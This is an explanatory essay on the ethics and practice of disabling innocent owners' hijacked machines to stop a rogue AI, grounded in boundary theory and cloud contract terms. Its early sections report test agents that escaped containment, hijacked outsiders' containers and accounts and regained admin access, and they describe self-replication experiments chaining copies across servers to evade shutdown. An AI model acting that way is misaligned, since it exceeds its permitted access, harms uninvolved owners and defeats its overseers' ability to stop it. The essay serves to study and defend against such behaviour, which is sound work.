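# Disabling hijacked machines owned by innocent third parties

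## Rogue AI on other people's machines and the ways to stop it

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of anyone entitled to control it. It needs computers to run on, and some of them may belong to uninvolved people. A hijacked machine is a server, cloud account or home device that an intruder uses without its owner's permission. To stop the AI, someone may have to disconnect, shut down or erase such a machine, usually at some loss to the owner. Whether anyone may do that, and on what grounds, is an old question about property and defence. Long before computers existed, courts and moral philosophers were arguing about whether people may pull down a neighbour's house to stop a fire.

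### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, meaning that software let them issue commands, read the results and continue without a person at each step. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and looked for the answers to the test in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 41 workers in Hugging Face's dataset service on which the agents had run their own code.

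The agents were targeting Hugging Face, but they also used the systems of outsiders. One was a customer of Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power. This customer ran an application connected with CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, in a container (an isolated software environment) on Modal's computers. An agent took full control of the container, and the agents used it as a relay to query other services, forward traffic, publish results and reach into Hugging Face. Modal stated in a short note that its platform and the isolation between its customers had not been breached, and that the intrusion did not affect any other customer's work.

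The other outsider had an account with a firm that OpenAI calls only Organization 1, which stores software packages and similar files for its users. This user's login details were already public. The agents had them by 9 July, and until 13 July they used the account to store replies from other services, further credentials and the payloads for later attacks. OpenAI found no sign of harm to Organization 1's data or systems beyond the use of the account. After alerts on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the activity, OpenAI began a controlled process to preserve the publicly accessible files and remove them.

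OpenAI (2026) reported, in a public statement that it updated through the summer, that the Hugging Face incident involved four accounts on four services. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. The company committed to continue notifying the owners of the services, who are not necessarily the account holders.

The models themselves ran on OpenAI's own hardware throughout, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own machines, without anyone's permission. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads it knew of from the family of research models chiefly responsible, and it caught one remaining workload on 29 July.

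### When the AI runs on the hijacked machine

If a copy of the model had been running inside the Modal customer's container, it would have kept running even if OpenAI had switched off all of its own machines.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described this harder case in 2024 and called it rogue replication. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such an agent might rent computers, in which case the cloud company only has to drop a customer. Innocent owners are involved when the agent hijacks computers instead.

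The leading AI companies once treated this ability as a warning sign in their safety policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Meanwhile, success on replication tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to institute figures cited by Air and colleagues.

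That institute, AISI for short, had broken the ability into four parts for a 2025 benchmark called RepliBench. To replicate in the wild, an AI must get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install itself on new computers, find money or computing power for further copies, and keep its access without being brought back under human control. Given ten tries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. But RepliBench scored the tasks separately, and an AI that can do each in isolation may still fail to combine them. Another 2025 test, by Pan and colleagues, had a model copy itself from start to finish and recorded 70% success, but the researchers had given the model access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in.

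Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the break-in and the copying together. They used a single prompt to tell a model to hack a server, take the login details it found there and install a complete working copy of a model on the machine, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. The server ran a web application with one planted weakness and no defences. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

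| Model | Successful copies, leaving out runs in which the model refused |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (weights public, one graphics processor) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (weights public, two graphics processors) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Claude models could not copy themselves, because Anthropic holds their weights, so they installed a copy of the larger Qwen model instead. Some models refused often, including the larger Qwen model, which declined 77 of its 124 runs. The newest Claude and GPT models in the test date from early 2026, and later ones would probably score higher.

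The chain experiment bears most directly on innocent owners. The researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, from three providers, and started the smaller Qwen model once on the first. It broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself there and launched it. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The whole run took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. Each copy had its own weights and ran locally, so it didn't depend on the earlier ones. One completed chain shows that this kind of spread is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it succeeds. In a separate laboratory series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third.

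This is still far from a rogue AI loose on the internet. The researchers told the models what to do and gave them the address of each target, and real servers seldom keep login details where these did. A host also needs graphics processors with enough memory and, for the larger Qwen model, about 119 gigabytes of free disk. Few internet-facing machines qualify, and Air and colleagues think that finding them would be the main bottleneck. This limits which owners are at risk, at least for now. A home router can pass traffic for a rogue AI, as the Modal container did, but it cannot run one. A machine that could hold a full copy more likely belongs to a company, a university or a cloud customer, though the smaller models already almost fit on home computers' graphics cards.

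AISI saw no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations up to late 2025. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when the researchers gave them access to a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure. The outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about a model going rogue on its own than about criminals using such agents.

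Criminals already use AI on other people's machines without having to copy a model onto them. Many people run language models on their own servers and leave them open to the internet, so anyone who finds one can send it work. The security firm Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. In June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Between March and May, Zenity Labs had caught three operators doing much the same on its honeypots, decoy machines that researchers put online for attackers to find.

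The most elaborate example comes from Symantec, another security firm. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reported in October that a Symantec honeypot had captured the full instructions of an agent built to run on hijacked models. The instructions covered about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, stealing credentials and databases, and managing networks of infected machines, and they allowed up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. The honeypot did not execute the tools, so the capture is good evidence of what somebody built and sent out but doesn't show what it achieved against real victims. The model that plans such an attack is on a stranger's machine, but it is the stranger's own model, which was there before the attacker gained access, and a human set the goal.

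In incidents documented up to the end of 2026, agents used strangers' accounts and containers, and criminals ran attacks through strangers' model servers. In laboratory tests, models copied themselves from machine to machine when instructed to. Nobody has publicly documented an AI system that broke into a stranger's machine on its own initiative, copied itself there and stayed. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026). In October Anthropic warned of AI-run botnets, networks of hijacked machines under common direction, with no central point at which to shut them off. One expert cited in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*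 (2026) detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

Some researchers object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a professor of computing whom Ortutay quotes, says the agents in the summer's incidents did what their training had prepared them to do, in test environments with very lax security. That is a fair point about blame, but it makes little difference to the owner of a hijacked machine. The owner gave no permission to the AI, its makers or a thief, and has the same remedies to choose from whoever set the goal.

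### Owners and responders

The innocent owner is the person or organization that has the right to the machine and neither caused the hijacking nor knew of it. The owner is harder to identify on a cloud service, because several parties have rights in the same equipment. Modal has the right to its platform, and the customer has the right to the container and what runs in it. Of these owners, the customer loses the most if somebody shuts the container down.

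An owner can be careless and still be innocent. By Modal's account, its customer had put the application on the open internet with no login, and had designed it to compile and run code from anybody who submitted some. That invited people to run code in an exercise, but hardly to take over the container and attack Hugging Face from it, and the customer neither caused the attack nor knew about it. The user of Organization 1 whose login details were public is in much the same position, and so are the people running those 175,000 open model servers. If careless owners didn't count as innocent, few hijacked machines would have innocent owners, since intruders mostly get in where somebody has been careless. Carelessness may still matter in deciding who bears the loss.

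Innocence also depends on what the owner knows, which can change from one day to the next. An owner who learns that a rogue AI is running on the office server, and leaves it running because the server is busy, is no longer innocent. OpenAI was never an innocent owner of the machines its agents ran on, because it had started the agents itself.

The responder is whoever disables the machine, which may be a state, a company, a private person or another AI system. An AI responder is plausible, since OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the July intrusion. Those agents were working on Hugging Face's own infrastructure on its behalf, so they had all the permission they needed. The difficult case is a responder acting on a machine that belongs to somebody else.

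### What a responder can do to a machine

The six measures in the table cover most of what a responder might do. They are ordered by how much they usually harm the owner, starting with the least harmful.

| Measure | What happens | What the owner has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic at the network | A network operator stops data passing between the machine and some or all of the internet | A working machine with all its data, partly or wholly offline |
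| Suspension by the cloud provider | The company that rents out the machine freezes the account or container | Intact data that the owner cannot reach until the provider lifts the suspension |
| Deleting the intruding software | The responder enters the machine and removes the AI's files and processes | The machine as it was before, if the responder removed the right things |
| Forced shutdown | The responder turns the machine off, with everything running on it | Sound hardware and stored files, minus unsaved work and any service the machine provided |
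| Wiping storage | The responder erases the disk, including the owner's own files | Empty hardware and whatever backups the owner kept |
| Permanent disablement | The responder damages the hardware or its built-in software so that it will not start again | A machine to replace |

The order holds for an ordinary machine in ordinary circumstances, but a hospital that loses its network connection for an afternoon may be worse off than a hobbyist who loses a disk. The order also doesn't match how much access to the machine each measure requires. A network operator can block traffic and a cloud provider can suspend an account without entering the machine. To delete the intruding software, a responder has to enter the machine, look around and change things, even though the owner may notice nothing afterwards. An owner who cares about privacy could well prefer a day's suspension to having a stranger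 in their files for ten minutes.

OpenAI used several of these measures in July, nearly all on its own systems, where it only had to consider what would work. It cut outbound traffic, terminated six groups of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. It then began rebuilding the whole affected cluster. The exception was the removal of the files in the Organization 1 account, a minor case of deleting what an intruder has left in somebody else's space, which hardly harmed the account holder.

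Against a rogue AI, the gentler measures tend to be the weaker ones. Blocking traffic made sense against older botnets, whose infected machines wait for outside commands, but an AI copy that carries its own weights doesn't need such commands. Blocking prevents the copy from attacking anyone through that connection, but the copy keeps running and can resume its attacks if the connection comes back. Suspending the machine does halt the copy, but this requires a cloud provider, which a university's own server doesn't have.

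Deletion works only if the responder finds everything the AI left on the machine. In the Palisade experiments, the copies differed from run to run in where they put their files, how they started up and how the weights had arrived, so a responder could not work from a fixed list. OpenAI had a similar problem on its own network on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A responder worried about such leftovers will be inclined to move down the table to wiping the disk, which also deletes the owner's files.

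Wiping also hurts the responder, since it destroys evidence. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in the files they had preserved from the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in its own response, and the match helped the two companies see that they were probably investigating the same break-in. Erasing the account would have destroyed that clue.

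### The question

Suppose a copy of a rogue AI is running on an innocent owner's server and using it to attack other machines. If a responder shuts down or wipes the server, do they cross the owner's boundary, the line around what is a person's own? If so, what could make the act permissible?

People who hold that nobody may ever interfere with another person's machine without permission would ask the owner, and would leave the server alone if the owner refused or did not reply. There are good reasons for this rule. The owner has done nothing to lose the protection that everybody else has, and a responder can be wrong about the facts. Air and colleagues point out that large transfers of model weights and busy graphics processors are among the signs of a self-replicating agent, but are also routine in any business that works with AI. The rule protects owners whose ordinary servers look suspicious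 from outside.

A self-copying AI can spread while a responder waits for owners' consent. In the Palisade tests, each new copy took between 30 and 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder. Owners who don't know their machines have been hijacked can't be expected to answer promptly. The responder also has to disable every copy to get rid of the AI. If 499 of 500 owners agree but the last doesn't answer, the AI keeps running on that owner's machine and may spread back to the other 499 by the end of the week.

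The owners of the machines under attack are as innocent as the first owner, and the AI is crossing their boundaries without permission. The strict rule does not protect them, because it limits what the responder may do regardless of how many crossings result. Changing the rule to let a responder cross one boundary to prevent two crossings would remove the first owner's protection in almost every case where it was needed, because there are nearly always two crossings to prevent when an AI keeps copying itself.

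## Whether a hijacked machine is still inside its owner's boundary

A rule against crossing the first owner's boundary protects the server only if the server is still inside that boundary. Some people would argue that the intruder has already broken through it, so a responder who shuts the machine down crosses nothing the owner still has. Whether they are right depends on what a boundary is, and writers use the word in at least two senses. Moral philosophers mean a limit on what others may do to a person, while some AI safety researchers mean a separation between an inside and an outside that an observer could in principle measure.

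### Nozick's line

The best-known moral version comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a line that encloses an area "in moral space" around each individual. Nozick largely follows John Locke, for whom natural rights determine where the line runs, though other theories would place it differently. Someone crosses the line by doing something to a person, without their consent, that only that person was entitled to do or allow.

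A person's possessions lie inside their boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* lists property, along with life, liberty and contract, among the rights that Nozick's minimal state exists to protect. For Nozick, the core of a property right is the right to determine what happens to a thing, by choosing among the options that other people's rights leave open. In his example, the owner of a knife may leave it anywhere he likes except in your chest. The owner of a server may likewise run it, lend it or switch it off, but may not use it to attack anybody.

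On this view, someone crosses an owner's boundary by making a decision that belongs to the owner, even if it causes no damage. A stranger who logs in and improves the machine's settings has crossed that boundary. The boundary also stays in place when the owner loses physical control of the machine, because a person can keep the right to decide what happens to a thing after losing the ability to act on that right.

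### Critch's measurable boundary

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defined boundaries in causal terms in 2022. Chris Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* quotes him as wanting to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". For example, a person can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing what, if anything, the bacterium wants.

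Critch divides the whole world, at each moment, into four parts:

- V, the viscera: the inside of the system, such as a person's organs and thoughts.
- A, the active boundary: the parts of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, such as speech and movement. These are the system's actions.
- P, the passive boundary: the parts that the outside mostly controls, such as the light falling on the eyes. These are its perceptions.
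- E, the environment: everything else.

Together, A and P form a Markov blanket between the inside and the environment. Someone who knows the present state of the inside and the blanket can't predict the inside any better by also looking at the environment. Critch's blanket is "directed" because influence flows out through A and in through P. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives the example of a light shone at a person, which affects the brain only through the eyes.

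Real boundaries leak, and Critch's two main quantities measure the leaks in each direction:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

The subscripts t and t+1 stand for one moment and the next. Mut(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average amount (usually in bits) that someone who already knows Z would learn about X from finding out Y. The probabilities in the calculation come from φ, a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. Agg is any rule for combining the results for all the moments into one number, such as taking their average or maximum.

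Infiltration is therefore any information about the system's next internal state and actions that is available from the environment's current state but not from the system's own current internal state, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the same kind of flow in the other direction, and it includes cases where somebody learns what is inside the system without the system having expressed it. The boundary is perfect if both are zero.

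Critch's definition also requires the inside and the boundary to together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. He describes these decisions with a rule that takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule leaves out the environment, so it can describe the system perfectly only when infiltration is zero. A server on a shelf makes no decisions that keep it in existence, so under this definition it has no boundary of its own and can only be part of somebody else's.

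A hijacked machine might well be inside a household's boundary. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, reproduces a list of Critch's examples that includes a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, and a firewall that separates a local network "and its users" from the rest of the internet. A home server behind such a firewall would be on the same side as the people who use it.

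### What the boundary goes around

Others who have taken up Critch's definition draw the boundary more tightly, including Davidad, the pen name of David Dalrymple, who has used the idea in a British government-funded plan for making AI safe. In a published dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Lakin suggested that Davidad meant the boundaries around moral patients, which are beings whose interests count for their own sake. Lakin's list included mainly humans, to some degree animals and plants, and perhaps nations and institutions, but not possessions. Davidad agreed, "to first order". He wanted to use boundaries to write precise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or shutting them out of cooperation.

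Davidad's answers to a reader's test questions, in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, suggest that the omission is deliberate. In his view, enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably pierces their boundary, because people can ordinarily move about and this person no longer can. Destroying all their food sources without touching their body almost surely doesn't, and he would deal with food and water through separate goals. If losing all their food leaves a person's boundary intact, losing a hard disk presumably does too.

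Lakin is more open to including possessions. He suggests that it may be possible to formalise and enforce the boundaries of physical property, but in the same comments he leaves open whether "membranes", his preferred word, extend that far. The difficulty, as a commenter on the dialogue with Davidad pointed out, is that property boundaries depend on culture, local law and custom, so somebody has to choose among several candidates rather than simply discover the boundary, as is possible in some other cases.

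Once somebody has specified a boundary, the causal definition offers a way to check what has crossed it. But it can't establish that the server in the hall cupboard belongs to one family rather than the next, which seriously limits what it can do for an owner. A researcher who used property law to settle who owns the server would be adopting something close to Nozick's boundary and using Critch's mathematics to monitor it.

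Companies and universities are more likely than families to host a full copy of a rogue AI. They might also have a stronger case that their machines fall inside their boundary, since Davidad's list extends, with a "maybe", to institutions. A hospital takes in information and makes decisions through its records system, so it would be hard to draw a boundary around the hospital as an institution without including its servers.

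### The argument that the boundary is already gone

The case for saying that a responder crosses nothing runs as follows.

1. A thing is inside a person's boundary only while that person controls it.
2. The intruder now controls the hijacked machine, and the owner does not.
3. So the machine is no longer inside the owner's boundary.
4. Acting on something outside a person's boundary does not cross it.
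5. So a responder who disables the machine does not cross the owner's boundary.

Step 3 follows from the first two premises, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4. If the argument worked, responders would owe the owner no justification for disabling the machine.

The second premise is often false. One of the agents in the July incident did take full control of a Modal customer's container. But an intruder who only wants computing power has good reason to leave the owner's work running, because an owner who notices nothing won't call a technician. People whose model servers are open to the internet can keep using them while strangers use them too. The owner of a hijacked home server can usually still read the files on it and can always unplug it. Loss of control comes in degrees, so the argument covers at most the control the owner has lost.

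The first premise is the more serious problem. The reply, which one could call the argument from title, comes from Nozick's theory of ownership. In that theory, a person becomes entitled to a thing by acquiring it when nobody holds it, or by receiving it from someone who was entitled to it. Theft and fraud are not permissible ways to transfer a thing. Nozick adds that a thief isn't entitled to stolen goods just because his victims could have given them to him. Owners can also abandon a thing, but having an intruder on one's server is not abandoning it. The owner therefore still has the right to decide what happens to the machine. A responder who shuts it down without permission makes that decision for the owner, and so crosses the owner's boundary.

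Premise 1 also has consequences that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose a second burglar steals a television from the first burglar's van. If boundaries followed control, the second burglar would not wrong the family that bought the television. Likewise, a responder who cleaned the AI off a hijacked server and then kept the server would not wrong the server's owner.

A defender of the argument could fall back on Nozick's knife example. The owner never had the right to use the server for attacks, so somebody who only stops the attacks takes away nothing the owner was entitled to. This is a better argument, and it applies to a network operator who blocks only the hostile traffic. It doesn't apply to a shutdown, which also ends the uses the owner was entitled to, or to logging in to delete the AI, because the owner also had the right to decide who logs in.

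### A door, a house and a car

Cases without computers are a useful check, since people's judgements about them are firmer.

A burglar forces a family's front door and leaves it open. A neighbour then walks in and looks through the bedrooms. The neighbour is trespassing, even though he broke nothing and the lock was no longer keeping anyone out. Likewise, a hole in a server's security is not an invitation to enter, even after one intruder has used it. If the neighbour had only pulled the door shut, he would still have touched the family's property without asking, but it is hard to imagine the family minding.

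The burglar has gone, though, so this case doesn't test what happens while an intruder is in control, but a squatted house does. Squatters have changed the locks while the owner is abroad, so she can't get in and they decide who does. When the police break down the door to remove them, it is still her door, though she may be delighted that they broke it. If they demolished the house to get the squatters out, she would complain that they had demolished her house, and nobody would take seriously the reply that it wasn't hers at the time.

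The hardest case for the argument from title is a stolen car that the thief is driving at a crowd. A bystander rams it with a truck and wrecks it. The owner could neither control nor use the car, and few people would say that the bystander wronged the owner. This may be because the car had left the owner's boundary, or because the bystander had an excellent justification for crossing it.

We can test these explanations by changing one fact. Suppose the thief has parked the car and run away, and the bystander wrecks it while the owner still has no idea where it is. The owner has no more control than before, so premise 1 implies that this doesn't cross the owner's boundary either, yet the bystander has clearly destroyed somebody's car. The two cases differ in the danger to the crowd, which affects whether the bystander was justified, but the car was inside its owner's boundary in both.

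### One server, three acts

Suppose a family keeps its photographs, tax papers and the children's schoolwork on a home server. A rogue AI has broken into it over the internet and is running a copy of a small model on it. The family has noticed only that the fan is louder. A responder could log in and delete the AI's files, shut the server down remotely, or wipe the disk.

The verdicts on these acts depend on which definition is used. Under the causal definition, they also depend on whether the boundary is drawn around each person or around the household with its network. The last column assumes that P, the household's perceptions, includes only traffic that the family has set its network to accept.

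| Act | Nozick's line | Causal boundary around each person | Causal boundary around the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the AI | A crossing, with little or no loss | No crossing | A crossing inwards, and outwards too if the responder reads the family's files |
| Shutdown | A crossing, with loss of use for a time | No crossing | A crossing inwards |
| Wipe | A crossing, with permanent loss of the files | No crossing | A crossing inwards, possibly no larger than the deletion |

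The sharpest disagreement is over wiping the server. If the boundary is drawn around each person, the server is part of the environment, and anything that happens to it affects the family only through their senses, such as when someone opens the photo folder and finds it empty. That is ordinary perception, so it doesn't count as infiltration. This result is reasonable for a definition meant to keep people alive and in charge of their own minds, but the definition is useless for deciding what the family could object to.

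Moving the boundary out to the firewall brings the files inside, but infiltration measures how much the outside determines the inside, not how much the family loses. The responder's choice to wipe the disk or not carries at most one bit of information. If no other outside fact matters, the wipe adds at most one bit of infiltration, however many photographs were on the disk. A stranger who saved a page of random letters to the same disk would add thousands of bits.

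The result also depends on what P includes. The AI came in through the ordinary internet connection. If P includes everything that arrives there, the formula gives zero infiltration for both the break-in and the responder's commands. Readers of Lakin's posts noticed the general problem. A comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* pointed out that viruses mostly don't pierce a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in. Another, on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, said that it doesn't help much to be sure that an attacker can only come through the expected channel.

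Davidad's test handles this case better. He would start with a simplified model of how the system normally perceives and acts, and count an act as piercing the boundary if it makes the model's predictions worse. A sound loud enough to injure a listener does this, but ordinary speech doesn't. Davidad designed the test for people, but someone could apply it to the household. The break-in would count, since family servers don't normally attack strangers, and so would the wipe. Deleting the AI arguably would not, because afterwards the server behaves as the model predicts again. Nozick's line gives the opposite answer on the deletion, because it treats that as a decision that belonged to the family.

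The causal approach does draw attention to privacy, which is easy to miss when counting losses. In *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Lakin divides a boundary into a unique ability to observe and a unique ability to control, and compares these to read and write permissions on a computer. A remote shutdown interferes only with the family's control, but a deletion that restores their control may intrude on what only they could see.

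### Restoring control and adding a loss

Davidad's test is partly right about the deletion, even if deleting crosses the owner's boundary. The deletion gives the owner back part of what the intruder took, whereas a wipe takes something the intruder had left alone. One can tell restoration from new loss by comparing what the owner had just before and just after the responder acted.

Before the deletion, the family shared its server with an AI that could read, alter or lock any file on it. Afterwards the family has the server to itself, provided the responder removed the right things. Similarly, when OpenAI removed the files its agents had stored in an outsider's account, it did almost nothing except give the outsider back sole use of the account.

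Shutting down the server halts the AI, but it also cuts the family off from their files. If the AI has set itself to start with the server, both the AI and the family's access return when somebody turns it back on. Wiping the server gives the family sole control of it again but erases everything on it. If they have a recent backup elsewhere, they lose only what they saved since that backup and an afternoon spent restoring the rest.

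Restoring a machine can still cross its owner's boundary. The family might have wanted to copy the disk for the police first, or to have a technician they trust do the work, and those choices were theirs to make. But an owner whose server comes back clean and complete has little to complain about except that nobody asked them and, perhaps, that the responder looked at their files.

This also accounts for what is true in the argument that the boundary is already gone, which is that the responder doesn't cause the losses the intruder has already caused. If the AI had already corrupted half the family's photographs, the family loses only the other half to the wipe.

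The case is less clear when the owner would soon have suffered the loss anyway. Suppose the AI was encrypting the family's photographs and would have finished by morning. A wipe at midnight destroys files that the family could still open but would have lost by breakfast. In defining compensation, Nozick asked whether to measure the loss of someone whose position is already getting worse from where he was at the time of the crossing or from where he was heading, and he left the question open. The answer affects the size of the family's loss but not whether the wipe crossed their boundary, because at midnight the photographs still existed and the family still had the right to decide what happened to them.

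A responder should also be slow to assume that the files would have been lost anyway. An AI that needs the server to keep running has little reason to destroy the family's files, and a responder who has already decided to wipe the disk has an obvious motive to believe the AI would destroy them.

### What the machine does for its owner

The family could live without its server, but people depend much more on some other machines. An intruder could pass traffic through a spare router left plugged in and forgotten in a garage, or through an insulin pump controller, the handset or phone app that tells a pump worn on the body how much insulin to deliver. Shutting down the router would barely affect its owner, while shutting down the controller could, depending on the design, leave a person with diabetes without the right dose.

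Nozick's boundary protects both machines equally as property, because an owner's right to decide what happens to a thing doesn't depend on how useful it is. But disabling the controller may also injure its owner, whose body is inside the boundary in its own right. Disabling it can therefore cross the boundary twice, and the damage to property is much less serious than the injury.

On the causal definition, whether a device is inside its owner's boundary could depend on what it does. A controller that reads a person's blood sugar and adjusts the dose does work that a healthy pancreas would do, so there is a good case for including it in a boundary around that person's bodily self-regulation. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021) make a similar argument about the mind in *How to Determine the Boundaries of the Mind*. They use Markov blankets to argue that the mind's boundary is nested, with smaller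 boundaries inside larger ones, and that it sometimes includes objects in the person's surroundings. A pump controller regulates blood rather than thought, but if a notebook can be part of somebody's mind, a controller can plausibly be part of somebody's body. This argument doesn't extend to the router in the garage, which does no work for the body.

This flexibility leaves the boundary without a fixed place. Andy Clark, another philosopher of mind, argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that in living agents the Markov property picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". A controller would be inside while the person wears the pump, and perhaps outside during the week they go back to injections. That may accurately describe how a body works, but owners need a protection that doesn't lapse whenever they put something down. A responder with an hour to act also can't rely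 on causal discovery methods to find the boundary. When Lakin asked a researcher in that field whether such methods could find the boundaries of real agents, the answer, as he remembers it, was roughly "yeah possibly".

Ownership should therefore determine whether a responder has crossed a boundary, and the machine's role should help determine how serious the crossing is. That role can matter a great deal, but it is hard to see from outside. Two identical routers may look the same in an internet scan even though one sits forgotten in a garage and the other carries glucose readings from a child's sensor to the parents' phones. Often only the owner could tell a responder how a router is being used.

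## When the owner's consent covers the shutdown

A responder who can reach the owner may avoid the problem of unauthorised access altogether by getting permission to enter the machine. The responder may then do only what that permission covers. Similarly, a neighbour who is given a key to water the plants isn't trespassing, but he shouldn't read the letters on the desk.

In *The Conflicts Facing Those Responding to Cyberconflict*, Dittrich (2009) describes getting limited permission of this sort. In 1999, as a security engineer at the University of Washington, he traced tools for flooding other computers with traffic to a company's hijacked server. He phoned the company and asked to examine the files in one account. The company agreed, provided he explained how the intruders were using its system, never disclosed its name, and published none of its unrelated data. That agreement would not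 have let him wipe the server. When other owners have offered him the root password, which gives full control of a machine, he has turned it down.

### What counts as consent

People use "consent" to mean several things. An owner gives express consent by agreeing to a particular act, as the company did on the phone. Contractual consent is agreement in advance to a type of act, usually in terms of service. A responder presumes consent when nobody has asked the owner but there is good evidence that this owner would agree. Hypothetical consent is what a reasonable owner would agree to, whatever this owner thinks.

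An owner who consents expressly or by contract has done something to give up their right. Presumed consent is only a prediction that the owner would agree, so it doesn't waive the right. Suppose a friend takes a bicycle without asking because its owner has lent it to him every weekend for a year. He has a good excuse, but if she needed the bicycle that morning, he can't tell her that she had agreed.

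Hypothetical consent is weaker still. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. In his example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned it was valuable, but that doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. Likewise, a responder may be right that any decent owner would give up a disk to protect strangers. That is a reason the owner ought to agree, and perhaps a justification for acting without agreement, but it doesn't mean the owner has agreed.

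### What cloud customers have signed

Contractual consent matters most on rented machines, where the customer accepted the provider's terms before the hijacking. Under its customer agreement of June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may suspend a customer immediately on giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services "or any third party". Customers also accept responsibility for everything that happens under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. They have therefore agreed that AWS may suspend them to protect third parties, even when an intruder created the risk.

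Google Cloud's terms, as of April 2026, address hijacking more directly. Google may suspend a customer immediately if it suspects that an outsider has gained access, and it must lift the suspension when the problem is resolved. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down everything the project is running and locks out its users. This can harm the customer as much as a forced shutdown.

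Customers have agreed to much less deletion. When Google Cloud warns a customer about malware, it asks them to remove the malicious content and then appeal to restore anything suspended. It marks a suspended project for deletion only after nine months and deletes it about 30 days later, though some stored data is deleted sooner.

AWS has wider powers of removal. Its service terms let it remove content that breaks the law or its rules if the customer hasn't done so within two business days of a warning, and it may skip the warning if the content threatens its services. Its acceptable use policy forbids attacks on any computer system and reserves the right to remove or disable access to an offending "content or resource". A rogue AI's files would probably qualify, but the customer's accounts and photographs on the same disk would not. AWS could perhaps argue that the whole virtual server was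 an offending resource, but even then it could protect outsiders by disabling access to the server without erasing anything.

The customer's data is less safe once AWS ends the contract. AWS normally leaves a former customer's content in place for 30 days, but it doesn't promise this if it ends the contract because of a security problem that the customer can't or doesn't fix, or to comply with a government request. A government could therefore make a quick deletion possible by asking AWS to drop the customer. It is doubtful that the customer has meaningfully consented to that. Anybody who rents a server can expect the provider to cut it off when it is used to attack others, but few would expect to lose their records under a clause about government requests when they had done nothing wrong.

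These permissions also apply only to the provider. The police or a security company can ask AWS to suspend a server, but the customer hasn't agreed to let either of them log in.

### Machines at home

A family that owns its server has no cloud provider that could suspend it. The nearest substitute is the internet provider, which controls the connection but not the machine. Martin and Andrade (2012), in *Battling Botnets with Digital Rights in Mind*, describe providers that warn customers by text message or email, and others that reset a customer's password so that the customer has to call the helpdesk, which explains the infection. They cite an analysis in which about half of all infected machines reached the internet through 50 providers. But they thought legislation had to clarify when a provider may disconnect or quarantine a machine.

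A provider whose contract lets it cut a subscriber's connection has the subscriber's consent to do so. That doesn't give it consent to enter the machines using the connection, some of which may belong to a lodger who never signed the contract. Cutting the connection also leaves the AI running on those machines.

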